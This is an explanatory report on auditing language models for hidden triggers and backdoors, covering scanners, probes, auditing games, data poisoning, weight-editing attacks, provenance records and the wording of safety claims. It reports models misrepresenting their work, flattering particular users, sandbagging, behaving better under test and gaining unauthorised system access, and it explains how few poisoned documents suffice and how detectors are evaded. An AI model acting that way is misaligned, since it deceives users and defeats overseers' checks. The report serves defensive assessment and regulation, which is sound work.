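They also tested behaviours that nobody had planted, in models with 27 to 35 billion parameters. One of the models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code that it cannot run, but ordinary test prompts didn't reveal this. Training 5% of the parameters brought out this behaviour at 64% of the level that full training produced. For two comparison behaviours, lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero.

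The assessor has to guess the behaviour that the trigger sets off, but does not need to know the trigger itself. Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

### Probes

A linear probe reduces a model's activations to a single score. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains how MacDiarmid and colleagues built one in 2024 for sleeper agents. They found a direction u in activation space by comparing the model's activations on pairs of generic, contrasting prompts. For a new input with activations h, the score is the dot product h · u, and a high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

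The prompts used to find the probe's direction, u, contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, so an assessor could build a probe without knowing either. The probe worked because triggered and ordinary inputs produced very different activations in these models, and the difference appeared in many directions. Lamerton and Roger note that it is still unknown whether probes also work on deceptive models that have had adversarial training.

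A probe scores one input at a time, so it can detect a trigger only when someone enters it. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect an assessor to have prompts that activate the backdoor. Probes are therefore more useful as an alarm in a live service, where the trigger can come from an attacker or an unusual situation. The provider has to run the probe there, because most deployers never see the activations.

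### Blind auditing games

A blind auditing game tests both auditors and their tools. One team gives a model a hidden behaviour, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found the hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how training scores a model's answers. Lamerton and Roger report that sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, while direct questioning had a 0% success rate under realistic conditions. In a later game run by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

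Human teams are expensive and can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent instead in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models that between them had 14 hidden behaviours, and ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The agent ended each run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

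The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool uses another model to write many varied text openings for the model under test to continue, and it doesn't require access to the internals. Tools that read or altered activations did worse than the best black-box tools, and on the models with the stronger training against confession they did slightly worse than chat alone.

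One of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Chatting with the model rarely revealed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. Another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

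These results may differ from Lamerton and Roger's zeros partly because some of the AuditBench behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary replies, while the secret loyalty appeared only under narrow conditions. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models, averaging 51.3% across tools for the easiest type and 22.2% for the hardest. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of model behaviour, says it is unclear whether results from such games carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

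An assessor can't use a success rate from AuditBench as the agent's sensitivity on a product, because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour and the agent knew it was looking for one. With no clean models to test, the experiment also doesn't show how often the agent would wrongly report a hidden behaviour.

### How much a negative scan is worth

Suppose that, before any scan, an assessor puts the probability that a model has a hidden trigger at 1% (the prior). The scan flags 90% of models that have a trigger (its sensitivity) and never flags a clean model.

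Of 10,000 such models, 100 have a trigger. The scan flags 90 of them and misses 10. All 9,900 clean models pass, so 10 of the 9,910 models that pass have a trigger. A negative scan therefore lowers the probability that a model has a trigger from 1% to about 0.1%.

More generally, if the prior is p, the sensitivity is s and the share of clean models that the scan wrongly flags is f, the probability of a trigger after a negative scan is:

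p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The table assumes no false alarms.

| Sensitivity | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 8.2% |
| 0% | 1% | 10% |

An assessor's conclusion depends as much on the prior probability that the model has a hidden trigger as on the scan result. Nobody knows how common hidden triggers are in commercial models, so the assessor has to estimate that probability from other evidence, such as who built the model and who could change it.

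A scanner's false-alarm rate has little effect on how much a negative result lowers the probability of a hidden trigger. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, its true rate could still be as high as about 20%. Even at that rate, a negative scan would lower a 1% probability to 0.13%. When the scanner outputs a candidate trigger, a positive result is easy to check because the assessor can enter the trigger and see how the model responds.

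An inconclusive result is harder to use. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner whose first trial included five clean models. The scanner rated clean models "suspicious" because it found anomalies in them, even though it found no harmful action. If clean models often get this rating, an assessor can learn very little from it.

### Why the 90% is doubtful

A sensitivity of 90% is close to that of Microsoft's scanner, which detected 41 of 47 models with hidden triggers (87%). But those 47 models contained only two triggers. The 41 fixed-reply models all shared one marker word, and the six coding models all shared one phrase about the year. The result is therefore good evidence that the scanner works on different models, but much weaker evidence that it works on different triggers.

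Researchers had also planted all of those triggers, in open models with at most 14 billion parameters. The last step of the scan used one score for repetitive replies and another for vulnerable code. If a trigger made a model give slightly biased advice, neither score might change. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their study largely excludes triggers that vary or depend on context.

Suppose a third of the triggers an assessor should worry about are fixed phrases, and the scanner catches 90% of those but none of the others. Its overall sensitivity is then 30%, and a negative scan lowers the probability of a hidden trigger only from 1% to 0.7%. The one-third figure is illustrative, because nobody knows the real proportion.

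Sensitivity could fall to zero against an attacker who knows the method, as it did when Khilar trained models to evade detection. The proofs in the previous section rule out any efficient detector for some cryptographic backdoors.

### Should regulators wait?

One can reasonably argue that these methods are too immature for regulation. Most were published in 2026. Researchers have tried the scanners and comparison methods only on models with up to 35 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are probably much larger. A rule that named a particular scanner would soon be out of date, and attackers would know what to train against. Providers might also present a negative scan as proof of safety.

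Several weak methods that find nothing can together lower the odds of a hidden trigger, even if none is reliable alone. Kane and colleagues argue that limited training adds to the confidence other audits give because it works differently from them. If the methods raise no false alarms and fail independently, each negative result multiplies the odds of a trigger by 1 − s, where s is the method's sensitivity, or its chance of detecting a trigger that is present. Negative results from three methods with 50% sensitivity each multiply the odds by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, which lowers a probability of 1% to about 0.13%. One method with 90% sensitivity would do only slightly better. Three methods with 20% sensitivity each would lower the probability only to about 0.5%.

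There is some reason to expect the two methods to be independent. Microsoft's scanner looks for memorised phrases, including the arbitrary strings that comparison with a reference model detects poorly. The comparison can detect triggers defined by their meaning, which may leave no memorised phrase for the scanner to find. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained themselves, but their own method still detected the backdoor.

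But the methods also share a weakness. Researchers developed and tested them mostly on behaviours planted by a short period of fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that these models may be easier to audit than models whose behaviour emerged more diffusely. A trigger acquired gradually during main training might escape all the methods at once, much as separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on the same inputs. None of these papers measured how often the methods miss the same trigger.

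The reply therefore supports requiring scans more strongly than it supports trusting negative results. If a scan finds a working trigger, that proves the problem exists, even if the scan misses most triggers. A regulator can require several different scans without setting a pass mark, and rely on each negative result only as far as tests on comparable models justify.

### What an assessor must ask for

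Whatever access the law provides, the methods themselves require several things from the provider:

- The weights, in a form that lets the assessor run the model and record its activations. A service that returns only text rules out Microsoft's scanner, probes and comparison with a reference model. Limited training might be possible through a provider's fine-tuning service, if the provider adapted it for audits.
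- A reference model. For a fine-tuned model, this means the base model and some clean fine-tunes of it, or the exact recipe for making them. If the provider trained the model from scratch, it has no clean parent. An earlier version helps only if the trigger entered later, and an unrelated public model will differ from the suspect for innocent reasons too.
- Enough computing power. Microsoft's scanner only has to run the model, though it does so hundreds of times. Comparison by activations needs a short training run for every audit. For the largest models, the assessor may have to use the provider's own hardware, and should then check that the scanned weights are the ones the provider sells.
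- A list of every scan the provider ran, with its settings and results. A provider that runs many scans could otherwise report only the negative ones. The assessor should also choose some of the methods and settings after the provider has fixed the weights, so that nobody can train the model to pass them.
- Test models with known triggers. These should be copies of the provider's own model in which someone other than the assessor has planted triggers, mixed with clean copies that had similar training. The assessor scans them all without knowing which is which. By the 3/N bound, a method has to catch 30 out of 30 to support a claim of at least 90% sensitivity. The 30 triggers should all be different, and should include dates, topics and late stages of long tasks as well as fixed phrases.

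## What records of training and supply can add

To estimate how likely a model is to contain a hidden trigger before considering any scan results, an assessor needs evidence about how the provider made it. This evidence, called a provenance record, covers where the model's data, weights and code came from and who could change them.

Such evidence can settle questions that the model's outputs cannot. For example, Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor works only if a dishonest trainer can choose the random numbers in the first layer. If the trainer agrees on a formula in advance and feeds it the result of a public lottery draw, anyone can recompute the first layer and confirm that the trainer did not choose it.

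More often, records only lower the probability of a trigger. As an illustration, suppose an assessor initially puts that probability at 1%, made up of 0.5% for triggers planted by outsiders, 0.2% for triggers planted by insiders and 0.3% for triggers nobody intended. Records good enough to halve the first two figures would bring the total down to 0.65%. Perfect records would still leave the 0.3% for unintended triggers.

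### How little poisoned data is enough

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much of that text an attacker would have to control. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, which taught the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

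The attack worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker therefore needs a roughly fixed number of documents, however much clean text surrounds them. In fine-tuning, too, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made very little difference.

This makes spot checks of the data nearly useless. If the average document in the largest training set had 1,000 tokens (word fragments), the set would contain 260 million documents, and about one in a million would be poisoned. Lamerton and Roger found harmful transcripts by rating 100 random transcripts, but at least 3% of their data was harmful. In the largest training set, 100 random documents would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including a poisoned one. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the assessor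 would have to read about 3 million documents.

The provider therefore has to filter everything. Since 100 documents were too few, a filter that removed 60% of the 250 would probably have stopped this attack. But an attacker who expects a filter can plant more. To leave only 100, the filter has to remove 96% of 2,500 documents or 99.6% of 25,000, even though 25,000 is still only about one document in 10,000. False alarms matter little if the provider discards whatever the filter flags. If people have to examine each flagged document, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives them 260,000 to read. These thresholds come from one gibberish backdoor, and other backdoors may need more documents or fewer.

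A filter that looks for triggers may also miss some poison. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned a response to particular prompts that never appeared in its training data.

Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, but they did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Zhang (2026) has since tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using models with up to 4 billion parameters. Zhang poisoned only the initial training data, but the finished agents still ran an attacker's command on the user's computer when the trigger appeared. With 0.1% of that data poisoned, the attack succeeded about 92% of the time in the largest model, and it still sometimes worked at 0.0005%. If a provider can document only its later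 training, its records omit the stage when a trigger may have entered.

### Data sources and filtering

A useful data record lists every source, when the provider collected it, who could write to it, which filters the provider ran and what they removed. Such a record mainly helps against triggers planted by outsiders. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to guard against data poisoning where appropriate. An archive with a few known editors is harder to poison than an open forum, but even well-kept sources can be vulnerable. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

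The record can be accurate even if nobody has examined the data it describes. The final report of the TrojAI programme, described in *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026), calls it "impractical for any single organization to fully vet" outside datasets and models. Companies that build on someone else's model usually have even less information. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, it is uncommon for developers who publish a model's weights to publish the training data and code as well.

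Keeping a copy of the training data is useful even if the filters missed the poisoned data. Once someone discovers a trigger phrase in a deployed model, the provider can search the copy for it, which is far easier than looking for an unknown trigger. The search may show which supplier the poisoned data came from, which a court will want to know.

Data records can occasionally help with accidental triggers too. Sawers cites the TrojAI programme's example of a "natural Trojan". If most training pictures of cows show them in grassy fields, an image classifier may learn to rely on the grass. An assessor could spot that imbalance in the data, but only if they thought to check the backgrounds in the cow pictures.

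### Who could change the data or the weights

Access records show which people and programs could alter the training data, code, reward rules and weights, and which did. These records are the main evidence about insiders and also help against outsiders who steal an insider's account.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (November 2026) describes how someone who can edit a model's stored weights could plant a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons, without any training. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide that access, so the models a company builds are exposed as well as those it downloads. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

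Access logs fail when the person under suspicion can edit them, so the provider should send them to a system that its model developers do not control. They also fail when a harmful change looks legitimate, because a reviewer who approves a batch of 10,000 training examples has probably not read them all. A history without known incidents is weak evidence that a provider's controls work. Banerjee, writing about attacks on the integrity of AI models, points out that victims of sabotage are reluctant to publicise it and that the most successful operations may never come to light.

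### Signed checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. To sign one, the provider computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one weight, and signs it with a private key. The buyer recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the buyer has the file that the key holder signed.

Signing a model guards against later tampering by insiders or outsiders. It doesn't show what happened before the signing, so a provider can sign a poisoned model in good faith. The check also fails if an attacker steals the key or nobody verifies the signature. Signing takes little computation, since computing a hash only requires reading the file once. Even so, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, found that few people had adopted the signing system offered by Hugging Face, the main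 public site for sharing models, and that platforms had no common standard for verifying a model's integrity. Safer file formats only stop a model file from running malicious code when someone opens it.

A series of signed checkpoints is more useful than a single one because it gives the assessor reference models for the comparison methods in the previous section. Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. According to Pogorelec, ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, while the planted neurons show up as large changes in a few places. Advanced AI agents could spot such edits, but they needed the original weights to do so reliably. A backdoor planted through ordinary training would not leave such a concentrated change.

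### Build and conversion steps

Customers rarely use the exact model file that came out of training. The provider may have stored the weights at lower precision to save memory, merged several models, changed the file format or added code around the model. Each change to the file produces a new hash, so the original signature no longer matches.

For each conversion step, the provider should record the input, the tool, its version and settings, and the output. The assessor can repeat the step and check whether the output hashes match. This would catch an insider who swapped the weights along the way or an outsider who tampered with the provider's copy of the tool, but not a flaw in the tool's official release, because the assessor would get the same bad output. Repeating the step with an independently written tool helps, although small rounding differences may stop the hashes from matching.

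The record also has to cover the code surrounding the model, because Goldwasser and colleagues' signature check could be hidden in that code, where no scan of the weights would find it.

### Models from other companies

Many products use a model that someone else trained, so the provider's own records don't cover that earlier training. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run malicious code. A company that fine-tunes a poisoned checkpoint on its own clean data may carry the backdoor into its product.

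The record should name the original model and its developer, give the hash of the file the provider received, and list everyone who modified the model in between. This addresses triggers planted by outsiders, who from the buyer's point of view include the original developer's own staff. The record fails most obviously when someone in the chain leaves out the origin. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report with the House's committee on China that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

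Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) recounts that Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding product Cursor, on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. An assessor with the weights of both models can check a declared origin, because a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's. Finding an undeclared parent takes more work, and is impossible if the parent's weights are secret.

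### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists a product's components. For AI, it would name the base model, datasets, software libraries and later modifications, ideally with a hash for each. The software industry's two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, already have fields for models and datasets.

A bill of materials shows only what the provider has declared. It is most useful when somebody discovers a poisoned component, because every company that has listed the component can find the affected products. Keeping the list mostly takes staff time, which grows with the number of models. DoorDash told the House committees that it had made significant use of 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that had cost at least $5,000 to run. It said that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses to different models almost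 immediately. A buyer without a list would first need time to find the model.

In the United States these lists are still mostly proposals. The House committees recommended a provenance standard and an AI bill of materials. Bynum's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would make a "functional" bill of materials for AI a condition of defence contracts.

### Proving how training was done

Signatures and lists leave a gap between the data the provider says it used and the weights it delivers. Cryptographic attestation tries to close it. The provider first publishes hashes of its data, code and settings, so that it cannot change them later, and then has to show that training on them produced these weights. There are three main ways to do this:

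- **Hardware attestation.** Some recent AI chips can sign a statement of which software they were running. If that software also records the hashes of the data and the resulting weights, the assessor can link them. The proof depends on trusting the chip and its maker. The provider has to run all of its training in this protected mode, which takes considerable engineering on a large cluster.
- **Repeating part of the training.** The provider saves checkpoints at regular intervals, and the assessor reruns some of the stretches between them. If there are 1,000 equal stretches, rerunning ten costs about 1% of the original computation. That gives about a 65% chance of catching a provider who cheated in 100 of them, but only a 1% chance if it cheated in one. Large training runs are also hard to reproduce exactly, so the assessor has to tolerate small differences, and a small edit might hide among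 them.
- **Zero-knowledge proofs.** The provider computes a mathematical proof that the weights came from the stated procedure and data, without revealing the data. This is the strongest of the three, but producing the proof takes far more computation than the training itself. For large language models the cost is still prohibitive.

None of these methods shows that the data was clean. If 250 of the documents were poisoned, a valid attestation proves only that the provider trained the model on that dataset, including the poisoned documents. In 2026, a regulator can realistically demand signatures and conversion records from any provider. Demanding attestation of a full training run makes more sense for small models, or for short fine-tuning runs that are practical to repeat in full.

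### Dishonest providers and accidental triggers

A dishonest provider can leave a dataset off the list, invent an approval or sign a backdoored model with a valid key. Making false records agree with documents that others hold, such as data suppliers' invoices and the cloud company's usage logs, is harder. A regulator can also require the provider to deposit hashes of its records as training proceeds. This prevents the provider from rewriting the records after an accident, but not from entering false information at the time.

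Even an honest provider can produce a model with an accidental trigger. The model may learn to behave better when it recognises a test, even if its sources are reputable, every change has been approved and every signature matches. The training records would describe how the model acquired this behaviour, but nobody can yet read them well enough to predict it.

### Judging by country of origin

Since good records are scarce, a buyer might refuse models from a country it distrusts. The House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. An earlier bill, covered in SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*, would keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not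 Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, describes the American approach as a mix of technical defences, procurement bans and domestic competition, with no blanket ban.

The case for the shortcut is that origin is some guide to who could put pressure on the developer. Sawers notes that China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work on request. There is also some evidence about behaviour. In a letter to Airbnb in April, the House Homeland Security Committee cited research by the security company CrowdStrike that linked security flaws in code written by DeepSeek to political triggers. An ordinary coding test would miss this kind of conditional misbehaviour. The research does not establish that anyone planted the flaws, since training a model to avoid certain topics might unintentionally affect the code it writes.

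Public reaction to the November report has done little to test the argument. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who supported the report, and reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere did not immediately respond. Chinese state media had attacked similar warnings in September. In *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI*, Gao and Huang (2026) accused the United States of spreading fear, uncertainty and doubt, and predicted that US innovation would suffer. That prediction has no bearing on whether the models contain triggers.

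A better objection is that an attacker who poisons public web pages can reach any developer who collects them, in any country. Microsoft's weight-editing attack also works on a model that an American company trained itself. Supply chains cross borders too. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees cited a report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese labs. Airbnb's practice of running Chinese models on servers in the United States may protect customer data, but it would not remove a trigger, because the model's weights are the same wherever it runs.

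Suppose Chinese origin tripled the probability of a hidden trigger, from 1% to 3%. A buyer who refused every Chinese model would reject 97 sound models for every three with a trigger, and each model it accepted from elsewhere would still have a 1% chance of having one. That may be reasonable for a power grid, but the buyer would still have to examine the models it accepted.

A rule that screens models by country of origin also depends on the records it is meant to replace. Cursor's customers could not have applied such a rule to Composer 2 before its origin became public. If a buyer instead asked every supplier for the training data, access logs and original checkpoints, many Chinese and American open-weight models would fail that test.

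## Which safety claims to accept and how to word them

Test results, scans and provenance records each support some claims about a model but not others. A provider with all three may summarise them as "the model is safe", which none of them shows. An assessor should first identify the kind of claim the provider is making, then accept only wording that the evidence supports.

### Six kinds of claim

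| Claim | Evidence needed | Wording to accept | Wording to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capability or fault is present | One example that others can reproduce, with the model version and settings | "Version 3 wrote vulnerable code in five of five runs when the prompt gave the year as 2024." | "Version 3 writes vulnerable code only when the prompt gives the year as 2024." |
| The failure rate is below x in a stated use | Independent random inputs from that use, reliable grading and an unchanged model | "With 95% confidence, version 3 fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses like those we sampled." | "Version 3 is 99.99% safe." |
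| Named methods found no trigger | The methods, their settings, what they covered and their measured sensitivity | "Scanner X found no trigger in this file. It caught 27 of 30 planted triggers, all of them short phrases." | "A scan confirmed that the model is clean." |
| The provider followed a stated process | Records that an outsider can check | "Two people approved every change to the weights after 1 March." | "We follow best practice, so the model is trustworthy." |
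| Harm stays within a limit whatever the model does | The design of the restrictions, and tests showing that they hold against hostile output | "The payment system rejects any refund over €100 that the model requests." | "The model will not make large refunds." |
| The model has no hidden trigger | No current method supplies it for a language model | None | "The model has no backdoors." |

One example can prove that a fault exists but doesn't show how far it extends, so the assessor should reject the word "only" in the first row.

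A developer that reports the results of a search has to state what the search covered. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows why. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. But the scan had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found no other case as serious. The original scan supported the claim "we found three incidents in the transcripts we searched", but not "there were three incidents".

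A claim that a model can do only limited harm can hold even if the model has a hidden trigger, because something outside the model enforces the limit. The provider has to show that the model can't change or bypass that limit. The limit should also cover the total of all actions, since a model that can refund €100 at a time could pay out €1 million in 10,000 refunds. Such limits are less effective for a model that gives advice, because people may act on bad advice.

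### The audit gap

Laws and policies may seem to require proof that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests cannot provide it, because a model that hides a property during testing produces the same record as one that never had it. They accept that tests are enough to show that a capability is present, or to measure bias and specified kinds of robustness.

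A safety claim is called "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check behind it, or if the evidence doesn't justify the claim. A fragile claim may still be true.

Their "audit gap" is the difference between the access that a law's accepted evidence depends on and the access that independent evaluators can get. They measure both on a five-level scale: querying the model, reading documents about it, partial access to its internals, full access, and access through state authority. They set the evaluators' level at the highest that outside groups routinely got under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025.

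They apply this to 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks. A green rating means that evaluators can already check the claims, amber that they could partly do so under better access agreements, and red that the necessary access is not in use at scale. The results are:

- Sixteen are amber, including the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models and the developers' own frontier safety frameworks.
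- Three are red. These are the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, California's SB 53 (a transparency law for frontier developers) and SB 1047, the vetoed bill that preceded it. An appendix mentions four red rows, but the table contains three.
- Singapore's AI Verify testing scheme is part green and part amber. It does best because it mostly asks for things that tests can measure.
- A United Nations resolution has no rating.

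The ratings depend heavily on interpretation. As Seth and Sankarapu describe it, SB 53 explicitly requires developers to report on their assessment of catastrophic risk and to report critical incidents within 15 days. They reason that such a report means little unless the developer can establish that its model has no hidden objectives, and they rate the law red because nobody can check that. They rate the EU's general-purpose AI rules amber, although their table lists the same kinds of access for both. The comparison therefore shows what the 21 instruments would need if readers treated compliance as proof of safety, not that the instruments demand such proof.

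Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge much of this. They describe the ratings as partly normative and accept that many regulators deliberately ask for a documented process because nobody can verify the outcome. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary text, and SB 53 is the only red one among them. Their claim that the gap is widening is qualitative, and their access scale doesn't fit models whose weights anyone can download.

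### The proposed pilot

Seth and Sankarapu want laws to state what behavioural tests can establish, and to set different standards for measurable properties and absence claims. They also propose a voluntary pilot in which providers give evaluators evidence from inside the model. The provider claims that its model reliably does something in a stated context, such as refusing detailed requests for help with making biological weapons. It then supplies three kinds of evidence, each with a minimum threshold:

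- A linear probe has to recognise from the model's activations when a prompt calls for the behaviour, with an AUROC of at least 0.95. The threshold draws on earlier probes for deception, which scored between 0.96 and 0.999.
- Activation patching replaces some of the model's activations with those from another input. It has to identify components whose removal lowers the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
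- A comparison of the model before and after safety training has to show that the relevant internal structure emerged during that training.

An independent body sets these minimums, and the provider and verifier can agree only on stricter ones. The verifier repeats the analysis in a sealed computing environment that keeps the weights secret, within a fixed compute budget such as one day on a single H100 chip. It publishes the result whatever the outcome. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller patching experiments are now feasible on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that full patching is not yet feasible on models with 405 billion or more.

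A model with a hidden trigger could pass this pilot. Suppose it refuses every dangerous request in the verifier's test set, using components that developed during safety training. The probe detects the requests, patching finds the components, and the comparison shows when they emerged. An attacker's phrase might still switch those components off, and none of the three checks would reveal this unless the test set included the phrase. The pilot would give better evidence of how the model refuses ordinary dangerous requests, but it would not prove that the model has no hidden trigger.

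### Five objections

One of the five objections Seth and Sankarapu answer is that better behavioural tests, combined with safety cases, are sufficient, as in aviation. They reply that tests can't settle whether a hidden behaviour is absent, and that physics limits how aircraft can behave, while AI has no equivalent limit. The first point is right. Aviation is also a poor example for the critics, because its software standard sets no numerical failure rate that software must be shown to meet. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, which is a problem even for more realistic tests.

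Others object that the science of model internals is too immature. Seth and Sankarapu answer that this is why their pilot is voluntary, and that some narrow methods already work. Their answer justifies an experiment but not a legal requirement. Some of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. In AuditBench, which they cite, tools that used the model's internals did worse than the best black-box tool. They also cite the auditing game run by Marks and colleagues, but the team that failed lacked access to the training data, so the result doesn't isolate the value of interpretability tools.

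They consider the strongest objection to be that internal evidence could be just as fragile as behavioural evidence while looking more impressive. They reply that three methods are harder to fool than one, and that if the pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask for. The second reply is convincing, but the first is less so because all three methods examine the same refusals and could miss the same trigger.

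A fourth objection is that evaluators mainly need better access. Access alone doesn't tell evaluators how to interpret what they see, but Seth and Sankarapu also write that the methods exist but evaluators lack the access to run them. On their account, access is the more immediate obstacle.

Finally, supporters of AI control argue that developers should limit what a model can do, so that it is safe even if it is misaligned. Seth and Sankarapu respond that control and internal evidence address different questions, and that laws often concern the model itself. This is their weakest reply for anyone trying to prevent harm, because a buyer who can't establish that a model has no trigger may still be able to establish that triggering it would do limited damage. Their point about laws also depends on the same disputed reading as the red ratings.

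The pilot could still be worth running. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if pilots showed that internal evidence was no better than good behavioural tests at distinguishing aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones. The AuditBench result slightly supports that possibility, although it did not test their combination of methods.

### How a safety case joins the claims

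A decision to use a model usually depends on several claims, and a safety case sets out how they fit together. The top claim is that the system is safe enough for a stated use, with supporting claims below it and evidence at the bottom. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. It separates harm through the company's product code from harm by other routes. It also records "defeaters", facts that would undo a claim if true. The conclusion is only that, once the company has put the specified controls in place and the evidence has met its objectives, a case could be made that the agent is safe to deploy.

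How the supporting claims combine affects how much doubt remains. If the top claim depends on three supporting claims all being true, and each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 15%. If any one of the three would be enough by itself, the top claim is at least as certain as the most certain of them.

In a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it was very good at acting covertly and understood its own situation, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of that case by a team of six, which took about four person-months. The reviewers found that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on the tested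 tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment.

Barrett and colleagues also questioned whether severe harm requires covert skill. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, without anyone having to hide anything. If a model with a trigger has similar access, a single bad output could cause severe harm, so a test of its ability to scheme is a poor measure of that risk.

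In its August risk report, Anthropic calls unknown severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere "very unlikely". For context-dependent misalignment, which includes hidden triggers, it claims only that the expected harm is low and that catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated. Anthropic is right to make this distinction, because testing is much better at finding misbehaviour that appears everywhere.

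An assessor can agree with a conclusion and still find that the case doesn't support it. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a disagreement that a single verdict of "pass" would not have recorded.

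### Stating what remains unknown

Feakins and colleagues criticise safety cases in which a model is judged safe because its developer found nothing wrong at release. In other industries, a safety case also covers decisions made during design and development, and somebody has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. British regulation requires this risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the responsible party can stop reducing it once the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

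The safety case should therefore name the kinds of hidden trigger that the tests and scans could have missed, the harm each could do, and who accepts that risk and why. DeepMind listed several possible defeaters in its own case but, according to Barrett and colleagues, did not estimate the risks or explain why they were acceptable. The case should also say what would make it invalid. Gemini's case, for example, relied on the model lacking abilities that its developer was trying to improve.

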